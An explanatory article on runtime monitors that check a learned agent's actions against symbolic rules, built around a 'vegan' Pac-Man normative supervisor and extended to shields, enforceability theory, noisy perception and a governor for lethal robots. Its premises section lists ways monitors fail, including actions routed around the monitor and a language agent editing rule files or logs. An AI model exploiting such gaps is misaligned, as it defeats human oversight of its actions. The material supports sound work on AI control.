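# Runtime normative monitors: checking a learned policy's actions against symbolic rules

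## What a runtime normative monitor is

A runtime normative monitor is a software component that checks each action of an autonomous agent against explicit rules before the action takes effect, then allows, blocks or replaces it. It sits outside the learned part of the agent. For example, suppose Pac-Man is at cell (2,3) and a ghost is directly north of him at (2,4). The ghost is "scared", which means Pac-Man can eat it for 200 points. A controller that has learned to score well will probably choose to go north, but a rule from outside the game forbids eating ghosts. The monitor uses the two positions and the ghost's state to derive that moving north would count as eating the ghost, and removes North from the available moves. The controller then takes its next-best move.

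The coordinates and the rule come from Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They call their monitor a normative supervisor and tested it on a variant of the game called "vegan" Pac-Man. The game has no real-world stakes, but its mechanics are fully known and violations are easy to count.

### Vegan Pac-Man and the policy that plays it

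The maze measures 20 by 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts scared for a while. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), which uses the same game, the ghosts stay scared for 40 frames and move at half speed during that time. Neufeld and colleagues score the game as follows.

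| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Each time step | −1 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Eating the last food pellet, which wins the game | +500 |
| Colliding with a ghost that is not scared, which loses the game | −500 |

The highest possible score is 2170. With two ghosts and two power pellets, Pac-Man can eat ghosts up to four times, for a total of 800 points, so the highest score without eating any is 1370. The game is a useful test of the monitor because the highest-scoring behaviour violates the norm.

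The controller in these experiments was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. A state s is the situation at one moment, here the positions of everything in the maze and whether the ghosts are scared. An action a is one of North, South, East, West and Stop. A reward is the number that follows an action, here the change in the score. A policy is the function that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

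Many methods get there by way of a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Once the agent has good estimates of Q, its policy is to take the action with the highest Q(s, a) in state s. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Q-values in the opening case were 420 for North, 260 for East and 240 for West. The agent goes north, but if North is removed from the list of actions, it goes east under the same policy and the same learned Q-values.

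A full maze has too many states for a lookup table, so the Pac-Man agent estimates Q as a weighted sum of a few features. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists these as the distance to the nearest pellet, whether the next move eats a pellet, and the number of ghosts one step away. The "safe" policy counts scared and ordinary ghosts together and learns to avoid both, while the "hungry" policy counts them separately and learns to hunt the scared ones. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran each policy for 1000 games without a monitor. The hungry policy ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game, and the safe one about 0.07.

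### Obligation, prohibition and what counts as what

The vocabulary for the rules comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what ought to be the case. Its basic operator is O, for obligation, and O(p) means that p ought to hold. Permission and prohibition can be defined in terms of O.

- Prohibition: F(p) = O(¬p). To forbid p is to oblige its absence.
- Permission: P(p) = ¬O(¬p). An action is permitted if no obligation stands against it.

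Permission in this sense is weak, meaning only that the action is not prohibited. Unlike with ordinary logical operators, the truth of O(p) doesn't depend on whether p is true. O(p) and ¬p can therefore hold together, and this combination is a violation. An agent can violate an obligation or a prohibition, but not a permission, which it can only leave unused.

Regulative norms are rules that oblige, forbid or permit. They are often too abstract to apply on their own. Neufeld gives the example of a prohibition on violating patient privacy and the fact that somebody has opened file X. The prohibition doesn't mention files, so applying it to this fact requires a second rule, which says that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. A rule of the form "in context c, x counts as y" is a constitutive norm. Constitutive norms connect concepts such as privacy to events that a machine can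 detect, but do not themselves forbid anything.

Vegan Pac-Man has one regulative norm, F(eat(pacman, ghost)), which forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Because "eat" is not one of the game's actions, constitutive norms specify which moves count as eating. If Pac-Man is on (2,3), a ghost on (2,4) counts as being in range to the north. If that ghost is also scared, moving North counts as eating it. The monitor can then conclude F(North), which forbids an action that the policy can take.

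The ghost also moves, and Pac-Man cannot predict where it will go. Neufeld and colleagues therefore use a cautious test, which counts a ghost as in range of an action if it stands in the cell Pac-Man would occupy after that action or in an adjoining cell. This test also forbids Stop in the opening case, since the ghost might step onto Pac-Man's own cell. South, East and West remain permitted wherever there is no wall. The person writing the constitutive norms chose to interpret the plain English rule "do not eat ghosts" as "do nothing that could amount to eating a ghost".

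### The loop in five steps

A monitor repeats the same cycle at every step the agent takes.

1. It intercepts. Before anything happens in the world, the monitor gets hold of what the agent may do or is about to do. The normative supervisor receives the whole list of possible moves before the policy has chosen among them; other monitors wait for a single proposed action.
2. It labels. Raw observations and actions become the symbols that the rules mention. For Pac-Man these are facts such as pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) and scared(ghost).
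3. It evaluates the rules. A reasoning engine works out which obligations and prohibitions follow from the facts together with the norm base, the full set of rules in force. Neufeld and colleagues use a theorem prover for a defeasible logic, one whose rules can have exceptions. With a theory that rarely exceeded 50 rules, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions in the vegan tests, and 97 at worst.
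4. It decides. An action that the rules forbid drops out, and the policy takes the highest Q-value among those that are left. If no candidate breaks a rule, the monitor changes nothing and the agent plays as it learned to.
5. It falls back and logs. Sometimes every action is forbidden, as when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost closing in from either side. The supervisor then offers the actions that break the fewest norms, and it writes a timestamped report with the state of the game, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened.

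The fallback varies widely between systems. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009) describes a monitor for armed robots. When the monitor intervenes, it must notify the robot's planning system, so that the system can replan, and advise the human operator of the possible infraction. Accepting the least bad move is always possible in a game, but a weapon should presumably be able to do nothing instead.

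### Why the rules sit outside the policy

The more common way to make a learning agent respect a norm is to attach a penalty, during training, to each combination of state and action that breaks it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) starts from this practice. An agent can still gain by breaking the norm, however, if the reward exceeds the penalty. If Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating a ghost and loses 150 as a penalty, he still gains 50. Designers must also decide which combinations to penalize and by how much, and Neufeld observes that the literature gives little guidance on either.

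The norm also becomes hard to find afterwards. In the 2018 experiment, where the constraint was "not eating ghosts", one policy pursued points, another respected the constraint, and a third component switched between them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) revisits this design. There, the ban on eating ghosts appears as a weight of −0.97059 on one feature, and a separate setting controls the trade-off between leaving ghosts alone and collecting more points. A reader can guess what that weight is for, but guessing would be unreliable with twenty norms and their exceptions.

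For a single unconditional ban, the monitor has no clear edge over training in compliance. Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with those of the trained approach, which had averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten per game over 100 games. With the monitor, the safe policy averaged 0.02 and the hungry one 0.043, at slightly lower scores. The monitor's advantage is that people can read the rules and change them without retraining the policy. To get a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the rule about orange ghosts. Over 1000 games, the hungry policy then ate no blue ghosts and an average of 0.79 orange ghosts per game.

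Unlike a prompt, a monitor separately checks the policy's output, whatever led the policy to produce it. Developers of a language agent, a program in which a language model picks the next step, can write rules into the model's instructions. These rules are as easy to read and edit as a norm base. But the instructions are one more input to the policy, and if the model produces a forbidden action anyway, nothing stops that action from being carried out unless there is a separate check.

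This independence limits the information the monitor has. The normative supervisor receives Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves are available. Neufeld writes that it has no knowledge of the agent or its environment beyond these facts and the norms. Even in a game this simple, the monitor missed a case. Suppose Pac-Man and the blue ghost are both about to enter the cell with the power pellet. At the moment of the check the ghost is not scared, so moving there does not count as eating it, and the monitor allows the move. The game then processes Pac-Man's move first, the pellet turns the ghost scared, and Pac-Man eats it. The facts were correct and the reasoning was valid, but the norm base had no symbol for "about to become scared". Neufeld and colleagues had to find the case in their records and write a new rule to keep Pac-Man away from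 such cells when a ghost is near. Outside a game the facts may also be wrong, since a robot has to estimate them from its sensors.

### From armed robots to tool calls

An early design came out of military robotics. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Lab at Georgia Tech, proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years. Communications of the ACM reported that he planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policy makers, then design a system and build a prototype. The design appeared in a 117-page technical report in 2007. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" in a summary reproduced by Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). By 2009 Arkin and colleagues had a prototype of the ethical governor, which restricts lethal action to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow, though it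 was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use it. Meanwhile, research on reinforcement learning produced shields, which are monitors that engineers compute in advance from a model of the environment. In 2021 the normative supervisor put a deontic theorem prover into the control loop of a trained policy. More recently, developers have begun to place rule checkers around language agents' tool calls, the structured requests by which an agent runs a function, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. These checkers use the same loop but face many more possible actions. Pac-Man has five moves to check, while a single payment call can name any amount and any recipient.

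## Where the monitor intercepts and what it can enforce

A monitor can intervene before or after the policy chooses an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call these arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The timing has little effect on which actions the monitor can stop, but it affects what happens to the policy's other preferences. In the opening Pac-Man case, the policy prefers North, then East, then West, and the rule forbids North.

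### Filtering, replacing and refusing

A monitor that filters, like the normative supervisor, removes North before the policy chooses, so the policy takes East. For this to work, the policy must be able to choose from a shortened list, which is easy if it has a Q-value for every action. Some policies assign probabilities to actions instead, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the corresponding formula:

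π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

S(s, a) is 1 if the monitor allows action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability the policy gives to the allowed actions. Suppose the policy gives North 0.7, East 0.2 and West 0.1. If the monitor forbids only North, Z is 0.3. Dividing by Z raises East to two thirds and West to one third, so East is still twice as likely as West. If the monitor allows no action, a default policy takes over.

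Filtering requires checking every available action, which is impossible when a payment call can specify any amount, so most monitors for language agents check a call only after the agent proposes it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) mentions one exception, Agent-C, which applies its constraints while the model is still generating the call. This requires control over the model's tokens (word fragments), which an outside developer may not have.

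In post-posed shielding, the policy sends one action to the monitor, which either passes it on or replaces it. This works with a finished policy that was built without a monitor. The drawback is that the monitor receives only the chosen action, not the policy's ranking of the alternatives. If the policy chooses North and North is unsafe, the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes an arbitrary safe action, which could be West or South even if East was safe and ranked second.

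A policy can send the shield a ranking of actions, such as North, East, West, rather than a single action. The shield runs the first safe action in the ranking and picks one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. If the ranking is complete and the policy always takes its top choice, this leads to the same move as filtering out unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacing an action also takes no more knowledge of the environment than filtering does. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a post-posed shield can return one of the actions that a preemptive shield would allow, preferably the agent's own.

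A monitor can also refuse an action without replacing it and let the policy choose again. This works only if the policy can respond to a refusal, as a language agent can. In the experiments in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), the agent learns on its next turn that the gate did not accept its action. The Pac-Man policy would compute the same Q-values from the same state and propose North again. The environment also has to wait for the second proposal. In Pac-Man, doing nothing counts as the move Stop, which the rule also forbids in this case.

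### Why halting enforces only safety properties

The simplest response to a forbidden action is to end the run. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program. (Schneider calls rules "security policies", a term unrelated to learned policies.) The monitor observes a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would break the rule. It has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

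Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows in a finite trace and cannot be repaired by later steps. It is usually summarized as the requirement that nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property is a rule that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy, and it typically requires something good to happen eventually.

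Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not perform a Send after a FileRead. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. On the trace FileRead, Compute, Send, it halts the program just before Send. No later step could have made that trace acceptable, so halting does not cut short a compliant run.

If the rule instead requires that a Log eventually follow every FileRead, a program that has performed FileRead and then Compute has not yet satisfied it. Halting the program at this point leaves the file unlogged, even though the program might have logged it at the next step. If the monitor lets the program continue, the Log may never come, and the monitor cannot establish that at any step.

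The general argument has three steps. Write B(σ) if the trace σ breaks the rule.

1. The monitor sees one run, so the rule must be a condition on single traces. This already excludes some rules about information. Whether a program's output leaks a secret depends partly on what the output would have been with a different secret, and that is a fact about other runs.
2. A run can end at any moment, so the monitor must reject any trace that breaks the rule as it stands. It cannot wait for a later step to put things right. A rule that it enforces exactly must therefore satisfy: if B(τ), then B(τσ) for every continuation σ. The logging rule fails this condition, because FileRead alone breaks it while FileRead, Log obeys it.
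3. The monitor has to reject a bad run at some particular step. So if B(σ), some finite beginning of σ must already break the rule.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. A halting monitor can still guarantee that no file read goes unlogged by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on reading files. But this produces false blocks, since the ban also stops every program that would have logged its reads. In the extreme case, a monitor that permits nothing enforces every rule of this kind.

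The converse of the theorem is false, because a halting monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A finite trace can show a violation, but the monitor can't prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting the program also stops the count, so the monitor can enforce the rule.

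In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this observation into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules with the same time limit. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which the monitor can enforce by counting ticks and blocking logins until the time has passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If no delivery has happened after three ticks, the trace is still compliant, but the fourth tick breaks the rule and the monitor can't prevent it.

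### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Many real monitors can do more than halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, model a monitor that can also suppress an action without stopping the program, and insert actions of its own. They judge the monitor by whether it is sound, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning.

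One of their examples is a market where anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples, in either order. Suppose a program issues take(3). If the monitor allows the action, payment may never follow. If it halts the program, it may stop a customer who was about to pay. An edit automaton withholds take(3) until it sees the next action. If that action is pay(3), it releases both. Otherwise it discards take(3), so no unpaid apples leave the market.

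If every run ends, the same method works for any rule that a computer can check on a finite trace and that an empty run satisfies. The monitor holds back all actions until the trace obeys the rule, then releases them. Two years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, extended the analysis to runs that may never end. In this setting, edit automata can enforce what the paper calls renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. These include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all.

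The method has limits even in theory. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and it always opens a new one before closing the last. An endless run complies, but some resource is always open after the start, so the monitor would hold back the program's actions forever. In the audit case, the monitor ensures that nothing else takes effect without an audit, but it doesn't make the audit happen.

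A more basic difficulty for agents is that a monitor can hold actions back only if the program can carry on without their real results. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot withhold an email until it has seen the reply. Pac-Man's next state depends on the move actually made, and a language agent usually reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next. In such cases the monitor must let each valid action through before the next one arrives. The 2003 report proves that under this condition, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, even edit automata enforce only safety properties. The extra power of edit automata is mainly useful where actions can wait together, as in a database transaction or, presumably, a batch of draft payments.

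Insertion can still help when a duplicate does no harm. In another example from the 2003 report, a cable car passenger must show her ticket before or after boarding. If she boards without showing it, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver. If she shows it again later, the run still has the same meaning. A duplicate would be acceptable for most reporting actions, but not for a payment.

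### Which norms a monitor can enforce

These results distinguish norms that look similar in plain English. In the earlier example, opening the patient's file X might create a duty to report the access.

| Norm | Does a finite trace show the violation? | Can blocking enforce it? | Can a monitor that files reports enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not open file X | Yes | Yes | Yes, by blocking |
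| After opening file X, report eventually | No | No | Only by setting its own deadline |
| After opening file X, report within 60 seconds | Yes, once the time is up | No | Yes |
| Report before opening file X | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A duty to report at some point gives the monitor no action to block. Monitors for language agents have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues describe a rule that a certain response must eventually follow a trigger. The rule stays pending after the trigger and fails only if the session ends without the response. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves a duty that awaits a later step undecided until the run is over. The monitor can then reach a verdict, but no action is left to stop. The gate that Zhang and colleagues tested could block an agent from repeating a finished step, but could not make it carry out a step it had omitted.

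With a 60-second limit, the monitor can detect a violation when the time runs out, but to prevent one it must file the report itself. It can wait until shortly before the deadline and step in only if the agent has not reported, so it barely interferes with a compliant agent. This strategy doesn't work without a deadline. The monitor also needs the means to act. Ligatti and colleagues note that it may lack a secret key that the action requires, and a report on why someone opened the file may require information that only the agent has.

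Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by turning the duty into a precondition. If the agent must report before it opens the file, the monitor can block the opening until the report exists. But this is a different norm, and it would be a poor one in an emergency ward because it delays access to the file.

### The guarantee and its premises

If a prohibition covers actions that the monitor can stop, the agent is guaranteed never to perform them as long as the five premises below hold and the monitor reasons correctly from its rules. None of the premises requires the policy to be well trained or well disposed. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form, in which a shielded agent can break the specification only after the environment has behaved in a way that the shield's model of it ruled out.

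1. **Every relevant action passes through the monitor.** Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending covers only those that somebody has identified. VIGIL's monitor works from recorded tool calls, so it has no view of what happens inside an opaque script that a call starts.
2. **The labels are right.** If a faulty sensor places the ghost somewhere else, the monitor will correctly derive from a false fact that North is permitted. The opposite error leads to a false block.
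3. **The rules match what their authors meant.** When Pac-Man ate the ghost that had just turned scared, the monitor had applied its rules faithfully, but nobody had written one for that case.
4. **A permitted response always exists.** Between two scared ghosts in a corridor, Pac-Man has no compliant move, and whatever fallback action the monitor chooses will break the norm. A monitor that halts the agent relies on this premise too, because stopping has to be permissible. For a car in fast traffic it may not be.
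5. **The agent cannot alter the monitor.** Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the monitor's memory or change its rules. Pac-Man has no move that could do either. A language agent with access to a command line might, unless its developers keep the rule files and the monitor's records out of reach of those commands.

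## Turning observations and actions into symbols

A reasoning engine works on symbols such as scared(ghost), and labelling is the step that produces them. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define it as a function:

L: S × A × S → 2^P

The function L: S × A × S → 2^P takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of propositions that are true of that step. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and P is a finite set of propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. In one example, an agent moves around an office laid out as a grid. L(⟨4,6⟩, left, ⟨3,6⟩) = {coffee} because the coffee machine is on cell ⟨3,6⟩. L returns the empty set for a step that ends on an ordinary cell.

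Parac and colleagues use these labels to track an agent's progress on a task. A monitor needs nearly the same function, but it checks each action before it happens, so it must use a forecast of the following state. If the forecast or any label is wrong, the engine can reach the wrong verdict even when its reasoning is correct.

The norm base determines which labels the monitor needs. Neufeld and colleagues create labels for the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, but not for food pellets, because no norm mentions them. People therefore can't always change the rules without changing anything else. Deleting the rule about orange ghosts takes one edit, but adding a rule about food pellets would also require new labelling code.

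### How moving north comes to count as eating a ghost

In the opening case, the monitor derived a ban on moving North from the ban on eating ghosts by first establishing that the ghost was in range, which is labelled inNorthRange(pacman, ghost). If Pac-Man is at (i, j) and the ghost is at (k, l), the label applies when |k − i| + |l − (j + 1)| ≤ 1, meaning that the ghost is at most one grid step from the cell Pac-Man would enter.

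Each action needs its own range predicate because each leads to a different cell. For Stop, that cell is the one Pac-Man already occupies.

In the theorem prover, Neufeld and colleagues write the rest of the derivation as one rule:

scared(ghost), inNorthRange(pacman, ghost), O(¬eat(pacman, ghost)) ⇒ O(¬North)

Because the ban on eating is one of this rule's conditions, deleting that ban stops the prover from deriving the ban on North, without any edits to the rules about ranges.

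Writing every range rule in advance would take up to 5,500 rules per ghost (220 cells for Pac-Man × five actions × up to five ghost positions per action). Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate only the rules that apply to the current positions and regenerate them whenever the facts change.

A small detail in these definitions can change which actions the monitor permits. In their 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues give the required distance as exactly 1, not 1 or less. Taken literally, this excludes a ghost in the cell Pac-Man is about to enter, so the monitor would permit North in the opening case. The wording is probably a slip, since the monitored Pac-Man ate very few ghosts, but a theorem prover would apply either version without raising an error.

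### Why the designers chose a cautious reading

Suppose the scared ghost is on (3,4) instead, diagonally up and to the right of Pac-Man. Moving north would take Pac-Man to (2,4), and moving east to (3,3). Both cells are one step from the ghost, so the monitor forbids both moves and leaves Stop, South and West. But the ghost may well move away. If it chose at random among four open directions and moved a full cell, Pac-Man would eat it only one time in four by going north.

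Neufeld and colleagues chose to treat any action that "could reasonably lead to him violating a norm" as a violation. If they had instead forbidden only moves that are certain to end in eating a ghost, the monitor would permit North in the diagonal case, and Pac-Man would eat the ghost in a quarter of such cases.

The cautious reading suits this game because a detour loses one point per time step, while eating a ghost cannot be undone. It also had little effect on win rates. In the 1000-game tests by Neufeld and colleagues, the safe policy won 90.5% of games without the monitor and 91.4% with it, and the hungry policy won 90.9% without it and 90.7% with it.

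The same reading would work badly where most actions carry some risk. A delivery robot on a crowded pavement could bump into somebody whichever way it moves, and perhaps even if it stops. Its designers would have to decide how likely a collision must be before a move counts as causing one. In Pac-Man, the word "reasonably" leaves that threshold open, and the range predicates define it using one step of the ghost's movement.

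### The ghost that was not yet scared

The range predicates take into account where the ghost might be after the move, but the label scared(ghost) describes the ghost before the move. This mismatch explains the power pellet case. The ghost was not scared when the monitor checked the move, but eating the pellet made it scared before the game worked out who ate whom.

Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the order in which the game updates its state. They compare Pac-Man to an agent whose circumstances change after it commits to an action it believes is compliant. In their earlier paper, they compared Pac-Man to an agent that cannot recognize that its act is unethical. The earlier comparison seems more accurate, because Pac-Man's own move changed the circumstances in a way that the game's rules make predictable. The designers could have defined a label for each action, such as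 "scared after North", which is true if the ghost is already scared or if the cell to the north holds a power pellet. The monitor would then have forbidden the move.

Neufeld and colleagues instead added their rule about keeping away from such cells. In their first 100 games with the vegetarian norm base, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without this rule and none with it. In the later runs of 1000 games, he ate no blue ghosts even without the rule, which they think was due to longer training. The rule blocks the move by construction, but these tests are too small to show how many violations it prevents.

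The same problem can affect any check made before an action. A norm usually concerns the result of an action, but the available facts describe the situation before it. Suppose a bank forbids overdrafts and its monitor checks only that the current balance is above zero. A customer with $100 could then make a payment of $5,000. The monitor has to subtract the payment first and check the result. Even this can fail if another withdrawal goes through between the check and the payment, unless the bank locks the account. Designers can calculate the effects of the action itself if they have a model of them. For other changes, they have to prevent interference or allow a margin, as the range predicates do for the ghost's next step. Checking after the action avoids the need to predict its effects, but by then the monitor can only record a violation.

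### Certainty and thresholds

The Pac-Man program gives the monitor exact coordinates. Outside a game, labels often come from sensors or other learned models, which make mistakes. These labels might say whether a person is a combatant or a civilian, or who receives a payment in a tool call. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026), people supply the safety rules, and a learned model uses camera images to assign a degree of truth to each symbol in the rules. The monitor must then turn these degrees into a decision.

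Monitors usually compare c, the probability that an action is permitted given the sensor readings, with a threshold β that the designers choose. The monitor allows the action if c ≥ β. If c is 0.85, for example, it allows the action at β = 0.8 and blocks it at β = 0.9. A higher threshold generally means fewer missed violations but more false blocks. To reduce both errors at once, the designers need better information, such as from a more accurate detector or a longer record of past observations.

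The monitor's decision also depends on where it applies the threshold. Suppose each of two scared ghosts has a 40% chance of being in range to the north. If the monitor counts a label as true only when it is at least 50% likely, it treats both labels as false and permits North. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one ghost is in range is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so North is more likely than not to break the norm.

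A monitor can avoid this by keeping the probabilities until the end and applying one threshold to the action as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a program in ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities. The program takes the selected action and sensor readings for the four adjacent cells, and calculates the probability that the action is safe.

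### How many errors to expect

Even low error rates can produce many false blocks when violations are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% would violate a norm. If the monitor misses 5% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted actions, it flags 95 violations and 198 permitted actions.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
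|---|---|---|---|
| Violating actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The monitor stops 95 of the 100 violations, but 198 of its 293 blocks, or about two thirds, are false because permitted actions outnumber violations 99 to 1. If 10% of the actions were violations and the error rates stayed the same, 180 of 1,130 blocks, or about 16%, would be false. A test set full of violations can therefore understate the share of false blocks in ordinary use.

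The same arithmetic helps in choosing a threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of violations missed from 5% to 10% and cuts the share of compliant actions wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.5%. The monitor then misses 10 violations instead of 5 and makes about 50 false blocks instead of 198, so it avoids about 30 false blocks for each additional violation it misses. This would be a bad tradeoff if the violation is an irreversible payment to a fraudster, but it may be a good one for a badly formatted report.

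### Shields that work from misread images

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway with a camera. Their perception system returns a set of possible positions instead of a single best guess. The designers choose how often this set should contain the true position, and the shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every position in the set. When they chose a higher rate, the sets grew and the aircraft failed less often, but it got stuck more often because the shield allowed no action.

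*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) compares shields that handle such errors in different ways. One of its benchmarks, TaxiNet, is also a taxiing task. It has 16 states, and its error rates come from data on how a real perception system confuses one position with another. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes each action. If the shield rejects the action, a random allowed action replaces it. A run fails if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line or turns too far from its heading.

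The simplest of these shields estimates the aircraft's position from the latest observation alone. The "Single-Belief" shield combines all observations into one probability for each position. The "Envelope" shield also accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, which are estimated from limited data. It uses a range for each rate and allows an action only if the action's certainty value reaches the threshold in the worst case.

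A two-state calculation by Scarbro and Mangal shows the difference, and it can be retold with a ghost. Suppose moving north is safe only if the ghost is far away, and the probability of this is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A detector now reports "far". It gives this report with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the ghost is far and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is near. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability that the ghost is far is

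0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

With a threshold of 0.6, the Envelope shield blocks the move. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would get 0.73 and allow it.

Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times at each of nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, with 20 steps per run. The table gives each shield's results at the threshold where it had the fewest failures. The last column is the remainder.

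| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Single-Belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield without memory had the lowest failure rate only because it blocked almost everything. Envelope's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than Single-Belief's, and the gap was about the same when the researchers chose error rates within the ranges to cause as many failures as possible. But when they chose thresholds to maximize safe finishes, Envelope usually did worse than the simpler methods on this benchmark. Envelope was also far slower, and was impractical on the two largest of the four benchmarks.

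The effect of the threshold is clearest on another benchmark, Obstacle, where an agent must avoid obstacles on a grid with 50 states but only three observations. Raising Envelope's threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 cut failures from 13% to 6% and increased stuck runs from 65% to 81%. On TaxiNet, failures fell from 43.5% at 0.85 to 25.5% at 0.90, then rose to 34% at 0.95. With 200 runs, each figure has a standard error of about three points, so some of that rise may be chance. This sampling error also probably makes the best of the nine thresholds look somewhat better than it is.

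A threshold β that is strict for one step can give a weak guarantee over a whole run. In these benchmarks, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is β^H, provided the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. For β = 0.9 and 20 steps, this is 12%, although 74.5% of the TaxiNet runs avoided failure. To guarantee 90% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.995. At 0.95, the highest value tested, the Envelope shield already left more than a quarter of the TaxiNet runs stuck.

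## The ethical governor for autonomous weapons

The ethical governor checks only a robot's use of lethal force. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan placed it between the robot's control system and its actuators, the parts that carry out movements and fire weapons. It receives a single proposed action and checks it before the robot carries it out, which makes it a post-posed monitor. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) traces the name to the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within set bounds. The ethical governor can allow a lethal action, block it, or change it into an acceptable one, such as an attack from another position.

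### The parts of the governor

The evidence generator takes in sensor readings, details of the target, the proposed action, and mission data such as the boundaries of the "kill zones", the areas where the robot may fire. From these it produces logical assertions, such as that the target is inside a kill zone or near a medical facility. It posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the governor's reasoning component reads. The governor recomputes the blackboard every time the controller proposes an action.

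The rules sit in a constraint memory. Each rule is a record that gives its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active, a short and a long description in English, and a logical form. The type, the active flag and the logical form determine how the rule affects the verdict. The origin and the English text let the governor tell people why it allowed or stopped an attack. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for instance, has this logical form:

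TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target as legitimate. If both assertions hold, the prohibition is true, and the attack would violate it. The English text forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula also covers targets that are merely near it, a cautious reading like the one in Pac-Man. The formula doesn't define what counts as a cultural landmark or as near one. The evidence generator has to define both, so these constitutive norms are in its code, outside the norm base.

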